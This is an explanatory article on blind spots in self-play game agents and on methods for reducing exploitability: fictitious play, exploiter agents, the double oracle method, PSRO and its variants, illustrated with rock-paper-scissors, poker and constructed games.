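# Exploiter Agents and League Training: Finding and Repairing the Weaknesses That Self-Play Leaves

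## What is a blind spot in a self-play agent?

Self-play trains a computer program, called an agent, to play a competitive game by having it play against its own current version. The agent starts with poor moves and keeps what wins, and its opponent improves at the same rate. Humans don't have to supply example games. The method has produced agents that beat world champions at Go and at the video game Dota 2. Because such an agent faces an opponent that is trying to win in every training game, one might expect it to cope well with unexpected play.

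*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment with simulated robots. Researchers trained a new opponent against a finished self-play agent, using 3% as many training steps as the agent had received. In a game where the opponent had to stop the agent from getting past, the opponent learned to fall over and curl into a ball. That is a poor way to block most agents, but it threw this one off balance. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later reported that the same method beat superhuman Go programs.

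A blind spot is a kind of position or strategy that an otherwise strong agent handles badly, so an opponent can beat the agent by steering toward that position or using that strategy. Measuring a blind spot takes a few ideas from game theory.

### What a perfect opponent would win

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Each player follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can observe. J(π1, π2) is player 1's average winnings when player 1 follows policy π1 and player 2 follows π2, so player 2's average winnings are −J(π1, π2). A best response is a policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The value of the game is player 1's average winnings at equilibrium.

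Exploitability is the distance from that state, counted in winnings. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

expl(π) = [max J(π1′, π2) − min J(π1, π2′)] / 2

The first term is the most that any player 1 could win against the fixed policy π2. The second is the lowest score that any player 2 could hold the fixed policy π1 to. Half the difference is what a perfect opponent would win per game, on average, if it knew the policies and took each seat half the time. Any built-in advantage of moving first appears in both terms and cancels. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some papers do not halve the difference. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) uses the "duality gap", and *A Unified Game-Theoretic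 Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses "NashConv". Both are twice the exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game, so figures for the same policies can differ by a factor of two between papers.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work by hand. The table gives the row player's winnings.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
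| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is vulnerable to an opponent who always throws paper. That opponent beats rock and loses to scissors, averaging 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Against the same player, constant rock breaks even and constant scissors loses 0.25. Any mixture of throws earns a weighted average of those three numbers, so none does better than constant paper. With the player's policy in both seats, the formula gives an exploitability of [0.25 − (−0.25)] / 2 = 0.25. Exploitability is 1, the worst possible, for a player who always throws rock, and 0 for one who throws each a third of the time.

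The rock-heavy player also breaks even against an opponent who throws at random, just as the equilibrium player would, so a long record of such games would not reveal the weakness. Judging any agent by its results has the same problem, because exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the agent, and the agent may never have faced that opponent.

### Chasing the last version

Suppose an agent always throws rock and trains against itself until it finds the best response. The new version always throws paper, the next always throws scissors, and the one after that throws rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but every version has an exploitability of 1. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses this example to explain "forgetting", in which an agent keeps improving against its current version but loses the ability to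 beat an earlier one.

Self-play assumes that the game is transitive, meaning that each agent has a rating and the outcome depends only on the difference between ratings, f(v) − f(w). In such a game, an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play keeps producing stronger agents. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, but most games have both parts.

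A real learning algorithm shifts its probabilities gradually instead of jumping from pure rock to pure paper, but that alone does not help much. Rudolph and colleagues note that the usual gradient-based methods can represent a mixed policy but generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in plain self-play. Some algorithms that learn the value of each action cannot represent a mixed policy at all.

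Cycles arise most naturally in games where players move at the same time or hide information from each other. In zero-sum games where both players see everything, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That guarantee is weaker in practice. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) examined records of online chess, a game with no hidden information, and found rock-paper-scissors cycles among the strategies people play. Czempin and Gleave also point out that convergence depends on the learner eventually reaching a best response. The learner may get stuck in a local optimum, or its neural network may be unable to represent the right policy.

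### Answering the whole past

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones, where self-play answers only the latest. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact course of the method in rock-paper-scissors when both players open with rock. The answer to rock is paper, and paper remains the choice for three rounds, until enough papers have piled up in the record for scissors to do better. Five rounds of scissors follow, then seven of rock, nine of paper, and so on. After 9k² rounds the record holds 3k² − 2k rocks, 3k² papers and 3k² + 2k scissors, and the best reply to that record would have won 2k points in total. For k = 1, 10 and 100 this comes to:

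| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 |

In fictitious play, the average of the players' throws approaches one third each for rock, paper and scissors, but the individual throws keep cycling. After round 900, the players throw rock 61 times in a row, then paper 63 times, then scissors 65 times. This cycling is harmless if the final agent draws its throws at random from the whole record. The latest policy alone always makes the same throw, so its exploitability is 1. This is the basic reason methods descended from fictitious play save old versions of the agent.

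Fictitious play is also slow. In the table, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, which means the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error shrinks at least this fast for a family of generalized rock-paper-scissors games when both players start alike, however they break ties. Wang disproved Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture that the same rate holds in every zero-sum game. In Wang's counterexample, which has ten actions per player, the error shrinks only as one over the cube root of the number of rounds. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that for any whole number k from 2 upwards, they can construct a game in which the error shrinks as one over the k-th root. Their game for k = 4 has 20 actions, and reducing the error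 tenfold in it takes roughly ten thousand times as many rounds. Fictitious play does eventually converge in every zero-sum game, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951, but when the best responses are neural networks, every round requires training a new one, so convergence may take too long to be useful.

### Strategies that training never meets

Robinson's theorem requires each new policy to be a best response among all the policies the game allows. This condition is easy to overlook in rock-paper-scissors, where one can read the best response off a three-by-three table. An agent that learns by trial and error has to find it by chance.

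Some children play the game with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If throwing the well takes a long, exact sequence of gestures and any slip forfeits the round, two agents that explore by small random variations will almost never complete the sequence, and they will learn from their failed attempts to avoid it. Fictitious play will still approach an average of a third each of rock, paper and scissors, and exploitability among the moves the agents know will go to zero. But a newcomer who can throw the well gains an average of a third of a point per game against them. Adding one answer to the well would not be enough to fix this, because the equilibrium of the four-move game is a third each of paper, scissors and well. The agents would also have to stop playing rock, a bad move that they played a third of the time when they seemed to have solved the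 game.

Fictitious play cannot repair this, because it only changes the weight given to opponents that training has already produced. Cycling can also occur when no strategy has been missed, since an agent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors can try all three throws from the start and still cycle forever. Forgetting how to beat a strategy and never encountering it are therefore separate faults that need different tests. Games against saved earlier versions will expose an agent that has forgotten how to beat them, but they cannot expose a weakness to a strategy that no earlier version played. Balduzzi and colleagues make a related point about any finite set of agents. They compare the gap between the observed agents and the full game to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner must try unfamiliar actions to learn their value. Someone who has seen only rock and paper,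 for example, will conclude that rock is simply worse.

An experiment in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating the second fault. The researchers took two small card games, Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and made the moves hard to carry out without changing the strategy. To choose an action, a player had to walk across a grid to that action's square in exactly the minimum number of steps, 10 or 20. A player who missed the square forfeited, which scored worse than any normal loss. The agents trained by regularized self-play, in which a penalty holds the policy near a reference policy and damps the cycling. Without the walk, this method reached low exploitability in both games. With a 10-step walk, exploitability in Goofspiel stalled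 at about 4 to 6, and with 20 steps it stayed near 6.0, which the researchers describe as no meaningful learning. Exploitability fell when they let training games begin from positions in the middle of recorded games. The scripted player in those recordings walked correctly but picked its card moves at random, so the recordings gave the agents no strategic skill, only access to positions they had not been able to reach.

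These failures are cruder than the blind spot of a champion program, since the agents could not reliably execute their own moves. A subtler failure can occur when an agent plays well in the positions its training games reach but has little experience of positions just outside them. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) includes a result relevant to this case. It compares two games whose payoff tables differ in a single cell. The row player wants a high number and the column player a low one.

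| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Row 2** | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.75 |

In game A the equilibrium is row 1 against column 1, and in game B it is row 2 against column 2. A learner with unlimited data on the other three cells has seen the equilibrium of both games but still cannot tell which game it is playing. Cui and Du proved that no method can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 in this situation. To find an equilibrium, a learner needs data on each equilibrium policy against everything the other side might do, including bad moves. The theorem applies to a fixed dataset, whereas a self-play agent gathers its own data and could in principle collect what is missing. But as the two copies develop the same habits, their games become less varied and unusual replies stop appearing. Lanctot and colleagues had similarly found that policies trained only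 against equilibrium opponents cannot generalize to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

### Exploiters and attackers

If ordinary training games do not expose an agent's weaknesses, developers can train a second agent to look for them. An exploiter is an agent trained in the same run as the others to beat them. It can lose to most opponents as long as it beats its target. Playing against the exploiter in training then pushes the target to correct the weakness. DeepMind, which used exploiters in its StarCraft program AlphaStar, compares them to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

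An attacker learns in much the same way, but it trains after the agent has stopped changing. The robot that curled into a ball was an attacker. Attackers are used to measure how weak an agent is. In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, but in a large one, a trained attacker has to approximate it. A perfect opponent in the same seat could win at least as much as the attacker does, so a successful attack proves that the weakness is at least as large as the attacker's winnings beyond the value of the game. A failed attack proves much less, because the attacker may have missed a strategy that works.

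Training an agent against its attacker does not necessarily protect it from new attackers. In the 2020 robot experiment, the retrained agent held up against the attacker it had practised on, but it lost to a new one produced by the same procedure and did worse than before against normal opponents. Czempin and Gleave suggest that such retraining may only move the agent to another local equilibrium, where it is still vulnerable to attackers it has not met. They attribute this to too little variety among the opponents. Adding exploiters does not guarantee that variety, because an exploiter also learns by trial and error. In the four-move game, an exploiter that never throws the well would find no weakness in an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each.

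## How does the double oracle method find and close weaknesses?

Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones, including the bad ones. The double oracle method instead computes the best mixture of the policies found so far and then looks for a policy that beats it. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised it for a robot that has to cross a building while an adversary's hidden sensors watch for it. The robot chooses a path and the adversary chooses where to put the sensors, and neither sees the other's choice. There are far too many paths to write out a payoff table like the one for rock-paper-scissors. But once the sensor positions, or the probability of each, are fixed, finding the best path is a shortest-path problem that a computer can solve quickly. The double oracle method therefore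 replaces the one large game with a series of small games and one-sided searches.

### Solve, search, add

In this literature an oracle is a procedure that returns a best response to a fixed opponent, and the method uses one for each player. It runs as follows:

1. Give each player one policy, chosen arbitrarily.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may only choose among the policies found so far. Linear programming, a standard optimization technique, gives an equilibrium mixture for each player.
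3. Search the full game for each player's best response to the other player's mixture.
4. Add any new best responses to the policies found so far and return to step 2. If neither best response is new, stop.

The best response in step 3 acts as an exploiter because it wins as much as possible against the current mixture. Running step 2 again repairs the weakness that this exploiter found. If the game is symmetric and both players have the same policies, the new equilibrium mixture does not lose on average to any of those policies, including the latest exploiter and all the earlier ones. It may still lose on average to a policy that neither player has found.

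Step 3 also measures how much weakness is left, because its two searches give the two terms of the exploitability formula. The value of the game lies between these terms, so a run with exact best responses can stop early with a known error.

In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock alone, the method needs three rounds:

| Round | Policies found | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Exploitability | Best response |
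|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | 0 | No throw gains anything |

Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.022 after 900 rounds of this game. The double oracle method also works on the four-move version, in which the well beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Suppose the first best response is again paper (the well would score the same against rock). The best response in round 3 is then the well. After adding the well and solving again, the method keeps rock available but gives it probability zero, so it has dropped a bad move as well as added a good one. This works only if the oracle can find the well.

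Exploitability did not fall between the first two rounds, and in other games it can rise. In a game with three moves, for example, suppose the second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. If double oracle starts from the first move, exploitability goes from 1 to 2 before it drops to 0. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with this pattern and a remedy called anytime double oracle. When this method chooses a player's mixture, it restricts only that player to the policies found so far and lets the opponent play any policy. In the three-move game, its second mixture plays the first move two thirds of the time and the second move one third, which lowers exploitability to 2/3. Exploitability never rises under this rule, because a player with more policies to choose from can always keep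 the old mixture. However, each round now requires solving a game in which one side is unrestricted, which is infeasible in large games.

### Why it must end, and what the proof leaves out

Every round except the last adds at least one new deterministic policy to the restricted game, and a finite game has finitely many such policies, so the method eventually stops. In the last round, neither best response is new. Neither player can therefore gain by using a policy outside the restricted game, so the restricted game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

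This argument limits the number of rounds only by the number of policies. *CAP-DO* (2026), a version that starts from policies proposed by a learned model, states that the method can add no more policies than the two players together lacked at the start. In the rock-paper-scissors run above, that limit was four, and the method added all four. The limit is of little use in a larger game because a deterministic policy fixes an action for every situation the player might face, so twenty two-way decisions already allow 1,048,576 policies.

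The double oracle method would take longer than solving the full game directly if it ended up adding every policy. McMahan and colleagues expected that most policies would never be added, since the robot has no use for a path with loops or a long detour, and their experiments confirmed this. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, the method took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while linear programming on the full game took 104 seconds. Across seven versions of the problem, the double oracle method took between 14 and 47 rounds.

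The double oracle method cannot finish until it has found every policy in some equilibrium, so a game whose only equilibria mix many policies must take many rounds. A game with an equilibrium that uses only a few policies can still take many rounds.

### A game that it climbs one number at a time

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with the bigger-number game. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1 at the same time. If the numbers are equal, the game is a draw. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

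Suppose both players start with 0. Every other number beats 0, but 1 wins two points and the rest win only one, so the best response is 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players always play 1 at equilibrium, and the best response to that is 2. Each round adds only the next number. Exploitability stays at 2 until the players reach n − 1, when it drops to 0. The method keeps every earlier policy, but the newest beats them all, so the restricted equilibrium puts no weight on the others. In this game, the double oracle method does the same thing as self-play with exact best responses.

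Playing the top number would have ended the climb immediately, but no player tries it because it wins only 1 point against a low number, while the next number up wins 2. A best response is the policy that scores the most against the current opponent, which may not be the one that is hardest to beat later.

Taking about n rounds for n numbers is no worse than the finiteness argument allows. The exponential gap arises because a very small game can contain very many numbers. Suppose each player writes a number in binary, one digit at a time from the left, without seeing the other's digits. To score the result, the game only has to track whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one is ahead but might still end up ahead by exactly one, or whether it is certain to be ahead by more. That takes at most five states per digit. Twenty digits therefore need at most about a hundred states, but they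 allow 1,048,576 numbers, and a run that starts from 0 has to go through all of them. A game with about k states can need about 2^k rounds. Starting from random numbers does not help much, because there is a good chance that both are in the lower half, and the run then still has to go through the whole upper half.

The bigger-number game never produces a tie between best responses. Zhang and Sandholm also constructed games with more restrictive rules, but there the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. The zero-sum examples with simple equilibria are:

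| Kind of game | Policies each player needs at equilibrium | Conditions for about 2^k rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Players cannot see the full state | 1 | Random start; no ties arise |
| Players see the full state | 1 | Random start; the worst choice among tied best responses |
| Players see the full state, and only one sequence of moves leads to each position | 2 | The worst start, and the worst choice among tied equilibria and tied best responses |

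In the second kind of game, the bigger number always wins 1 point, so every number above the opponent's is an equally good answer. The method climbs slowly only if it keeps choosing the smallest of them, and random choices would usually skip many numbers at once. For the third kind, which branches like an ordinary game tree, nobody has shown that the method is still exponentially slow when it breaks ties fairly. Zhang and Sandholm suggest adding a best response only if it gains more than some minimum amount. With that rule, their game-tree example no longer makes the method exponentially slow, but the bigger-number game is unaffected because each new number gains 2 points.

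These games were built to be difficult. Zhang and Sandholm remark that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. But strong play is a less demanding standard than low exploitability. For example, a player who has reached 100 beats everyone on a lower number but still loses 2 points a game to a player on 101.

Changing which policies the method adds can sometimes avoid the climb. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds exploration and selection to the usual procedure. It proves that in some games the ordinary method performs at its worst case while the new one needs at most four rounds on average, provided that the equilibrium uses a single policy. The proof assumes exact best responses, and according to the paper, a useful bound for games in general is hard to obtain.

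### Mixing at every decision

Part of the difficulty is that the ordinary double oracle method treats a whole plan of play as a single item. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two tables of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses the table, both players see the choice, and then they throw. Player 2 needs a throw for each table, which makes nine possible policies, such as rock at both tables, or rock at the first and paper at the second. The method draws one complete policy before the game starts, so it has to discover each combination separately. It added all nine in 122 of 150 runs from random starting policies.

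Extensive-form double oracle, or XDO, builds the restricted game from individual actions. At each decision point, a player may take any action that at least one of the policies found so far would take there. If player 2 has found "rock at both", "paper at both" and "scissors at both", all nine combinations become available. XDO therefore needs at most as many rounds as there are information states, the situations that a player can tell apart. The limit for the ordinary method grows exponentially with that number.

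The difference is large in a game where chance first selects one of k identical matching games, each with n actions. XDO finishes in 2n rounds however many matching games there are, while the best known upper limit for the ordinary method is 2n^k rounds. With ten matching games of three actions each, XDO takes 6 rounds, and the upper limit for the ordinary method is 118,098. In Leduc poker, a small poker game with six cards, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than the ordinary method was after 150.

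The number of rounds understates XDO's total work, however, because later rounds take more computation. XDO solves each restricted game only approximately, and it halves the permitted error every time it expands the game. Since the solver's error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps, halving it takes four times as many steps. After ten expansions, a round takes about a million times as many steps as it did at the start. In *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) showed that the total work can therefore be exponential in the number of information states. Their Periodic Double Oracle looks for a new best response after a fixed number of solver steps, however accurate the solution is by then, which makes the total work polynomial. With a check every 50 steps, it reached low exploitability much faster than XDO in Leduc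 poker, measured by the total number of situations each algorithm visited.

### Expanding the game while learning it

*Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of not waiting for an exact solution. Its players play the restricted game repeatedly without ever solving it. Each player keeps a weight for every policy it has found, which sets how often it uses that policy. After every step, the player updates the weights by the multiplicative weights method, multiplying each by exp(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, so policies that lose less are used relatively more often. Each player also computes a best response, in the full game, to the opponent's average play since a policy was last added. If this response is a new policy, the player adds it and resets its weights to be equal.

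Dinh and colleagues proved that the players' average policies approach equilibrium at the rate O(√(k ln k / T)), where k is the number of policies in the larger of the two final populations and T is the number of learning steps. With payoffs between 0 and 1, 100 policies in each population and a million steps, the bound is about 0.03.

The formula does not include n, the size of the full game, but the bound can still be worse than the O(√(ln n / T)) bound for multiplicative weights on all n policies. For k = 100 and a billion policies, k ln k is about 460 and ln n is about 21, so after taking square roots, the online double oracle bound is nearly five times larger. The method saves computation by updating 100 weights at each step instead of a billion, as long as the oracle can find best responses without checking every policy.

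The other difficulty is that k is known only after the run. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that k can equal the number of policies in the whole game and that no one has proved a useful upper limit. In their experiments with random payoff tables, k levelled off as they enlarged the game and depended mainly on how many policies the equilibrium used. But in the bigger-number game, k grows to n with this method too. The best response to any mixture of the numbers from 0 to 100 is at most 101, so the players still climb one number at a time.

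A limit on k requires an assumption about the game. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) assume that each player has a small, unknown set of r policies, each of which earns more than any policy outside the set, whatever the opponent does. A best response then always comes from this set, so a method that adds only best responses can add at most r policies per player after the first. Their motivating example is the set of sensible sentences among all possible strings of words. The bigger-number game has no such set, because the best number to play changes with the opponent's number.

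### Giving a new policy the weight it would have earned

Online double oracle discards what the players have learned each time it resets the weights. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) keep the existing weights and give each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start.

This takes only one calculation, without replaying the whole run. A policy's expected winnings against a mixture are the weighted average of its winnings against each part. Its total over τ past steps is therefore τu, where u is what it would win against the opponent's average play over those steps. The new policy's weight is then proportional to exp(ητu), on the same scale as the other policies' weights.

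For example, suppose a player has two policies with weights 2 and 1, and adds a third with a reconstructed weight of 3. The player now uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first is still twice as likely as the second. A reset would have given each policy a probability of 1/3.

The reconstruction makes the weights consistent, but the new policy was still unavailable in the games already played. The proof accounts for this with an insertion cost, the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight after the addition to the total before. In the example, that is ln(6/3), or about 0.69. If the insertion costs and a small term for the starting policies total at most a constant times k, exploitability over the discovered policies is O(√(k/T)). This improves on the online double oracle rate by a factor of √(ln k), or about 2.1 for k = 100, ignoring any difference in the constants.

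The assumption holds if no newcomer takes almost all of the play when it arrives. This is not guaranteed, because the method chooses each newcomer for doing best against the opponent's past play, and the newcomer's advantage in weight grows exponentially with the length of that play. A newcomer that takes half the play adds a penalty of 0.69, but one that takes 99.9% adds 6.9. Wang and colleagues measured the total penalty per policy over runs of up to 65,536 steps. It never exceeded 0.71 in Kuhn poker or 1.03 in Leduc poker. In random payoff tables, the maximum rose from 2.8 with 25 policies per player to 4.0 with 250. These figures make the assumption plausible for such games, although the runs used a fixed learning rate and the theorem requires one that depends on k and T.

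A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the policies already discovered. Full exploitability also includes whatever an opponent could gain with policies that neither player has found. If two players of the bigger-number game know only the numbers from 0 to 7, their exploitability over those numbers can go to zero while anyone who plays 8 still wins 2 points a game. An exact best-response search would reveal this weakness, but the theorem does not bound how long the algorithm will take to fix it.

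The experiments compare the methods after 200 best-response searches per player. The figures below are exploitability as a fraction of the largest payoff in each game. The discounted version reduces the influence of the past by a factor that Wang and colleagues chose for each game after seeing the results.

| Game | Online double oracle | Virtual | Discounted virtual | Ordinary double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
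| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

Virtual Double Oracle improved on the online method in four of these five games but did much worse in Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins among several battlefields. The 2003 algorithm had the lowest exploitability in all five, but it solves every restricted game exactly, and a count of searches leaves out that work. Dinh and colleagues had found that the online method did much better than ordinary double oracle on payoff tables, but they counted every learning step the ordinary method spent on the restricted games. Which method needs less computation therefore depends on whether the searches or the restricted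 games take up more of it. In the robot problem, the search for the best path took at least 90% of the running time.

Wang and colleagues also ran the methods with faulty best responses, replacing the chosen action with a random one 10% of the time. Virtual Double Oracle was then more exploitable than the online method in both Leduc poker (0.031 against 0.022) and Goofspiel (0.300 against 0.208). The discounted version still did best in both games, but only when it reduced the influence of the past by a factor of 50. They attribute these results to the full history giving too much weight to early, inaccurate responses.

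## How does the method work when best responses must be learned?

The double oracle method needs an exact search for best responses, but video games and large card games have far too many situations to search this way. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues replaced the search with reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many games against the opponent's current mixture of policies and gradually does more of whatever scored well. They named the method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO.

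### The training loop

PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player and a table of average winnings for every pairing. Each population starts with one policy that picks its actions at random. A round then goes as follows:

1. A procedure called the meta-solver uses the payoff table to decide how often each policy plays.
2. Each player trains a new policy. Before every training game, the program draws an opponent from the other player's population with those probabilities. The opponent does not learn.
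3. The new policies join their populations.
4. The program simulates games between the new policies and the existing ones to fill in the new row and column of the table.

Freezing the opponents turns step 2 into an ordinary problem with a single learner, so the learner can use any reinforcement learning algorithm. In self-play, the opponent changes while the agent learns, so many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees.

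The payoffs in the table are only estimates. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games for each pair of policies in their poker and Goofspiel experiments with neural networks. If every game ends in a win or loss of one point, an average over 3,000 games has a standard error of up to 0.018. With 20 policies per player there are 400 pairs, so filling the table takes 1.2 million games, none of which are used for training.

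Several older methods are special cases of this loop and differ only in the opponent mixture:

| Opponents in training | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the policy the other player is training now | Self-play |
| Only the other player's latest finished policy | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| All finished policies equally often | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle |

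Lanctot and colleagues wanted something between the last two. Fictitious play takes no account of how good the old policies are, while an equilibrium may leave most of them out, so the new policy gets no practice against them. Their own meta-solver, projected replicator dynamics, starts from an equation borrowed from evolutionary biology:

dx_k/dt = x_k [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy]

Here x and y are the two players' mixtures and A is the payoff table. A policy's share x_k grows when its winnings against the opponent's mixture, (Ay)_k, exceed the average winnings of the player's own mixture, xᵀAy. The projection then keeps every share at or above γ divided by the number of policies. If the population consists of rock and paper, the equation alone raises paper's share to nearly 1. With γ = 0.4, rock keeps a share of 0.2, so the next policy still practises against it.

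### Partners who trained apart

Lanctot and colleagues first used PSRO to study a fault they called joint-policy correlation, in which agents that learn together fit their play too closely to each other's. Their main test was laser tag on a small grid, where each player sees only part of the map and scores a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. The researchers repeated the training several times with different random seeds, then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. They measured the share of reward that players lost when paired with a player from another run instead of their training partner.

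"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" compared independent learners with deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel form of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies at once. Each level trains against slightly outdated copies of the other policies at its own level and below.

| Map | Loss, independent learners | Loss, parallel PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 34.2% | 5.5% |
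| Middle | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Largest | 71.7% | 15.0% |

(The average rewards printed for the middle map imply losses of about 61% and 13% instead, but they support the same conclusion.) On the largest map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five cut it to 15.6%, so the last five levels added little. In two other grid games, where the players didn't need to coordinate, independent learners lost almost no reward when paired with players they hadn't trained with.

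These results support training against a population, but they don't measure exploitability. The unfamiliar opponents were trained the same way and were not trying to find a weakness. Laser tag is also not zero-sum, since a player who is hit loses no points. The measure itself adds both players' rewards.

### Poker, where the exact answer is available

Leduc poker is small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses. Lanctot and colleagues used it to compare PSRO and its parallel form with neural fictitious self-play, in which a network learns to imitate the average of an agent's past play. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. For reference, they also ran counterfactual regret minimization, a standard poker algorithm that goes through the entire game tree. After 500 iterations, its NashConv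 was 0.064, which is an exploitability of 0.032 chips per hand. In later experiments by McAleer and colleagues, both PSRO and their improved version of it still ended with far higher exploitability than counterfactual regret minimization can reach.

The likely reason, which also motivated XDO, is that PSRO draws one complete policy before each game, while fictitious self-play mixes at every decision. PSRO did win more than fictitious self-play against fixed opponents, including a random player. A γ of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while 0.1 was best for beating fixed opponents. Like XDO, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) keeps the restricted game as a tree, but for bargaining and other games that are not zero-sum.

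### When the learner finds nothing

The double oracle method has reached an equilibrium when an exact search finds no improvement, but if the search is done by a learner, the mixture may still be exploitable because the learner can miss an improvement. In the four-move game, where the well beats rock and scissors, a learner that never learns to play the well gains nothing against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors. PSRO then stops, although the mixture's true exploitability is 1/3.

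If the learner's policies always came within ε of a best response, true exploitability could exceed the measured gain by at most ε. Reinforcement learning provides no such ε for a large game. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, cite the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a mixture that the learner has failed to beat, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

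PSRO keeps a weaker guarantee. In a finite game where the learner trains against the equilibrium mixture of opponents, PSRO converges as long as the learner has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. A learner that discovers the well in one training run out of a million meets this condition, so the guarantee is no help if PSRO is stopped after a hundred rounds.

Even a learner that finds exact best responses may be training against a poorly chosen mixture. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that no meta-solver can always avoid this if it uses only the table of payoffs between known policies. For any such meta-solver and any N, there is a game with N policies per player in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either fails to reach equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every policy. Improvements to PSRO therefore need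 information from outside the table, or need to add policies that are not plain best responses.

### Rewarding new policies for being different

One approach is to make the population more varied. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a diversity score that counts only variety that affects results. It adds up the first policy's winnings from every pairing it wins, weighted by how often the pairing occurs under the equilibrium mixture over the population. Rock, paper and scissors score 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves the score at 1/3, and a population in which one policy beats all the others scores zero.

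The rectified Nash response algorithm trains a new policy from each policy in the equilibrium mixture, using only opponents that the original policy already beats or ties, in order to build on its strengths and ignore its weaknesses. On Colonel Blotto and a continuous variant, it produced stronger populations than the ordinary equilibrium method, and both methods produced far stronger populations than self-play.

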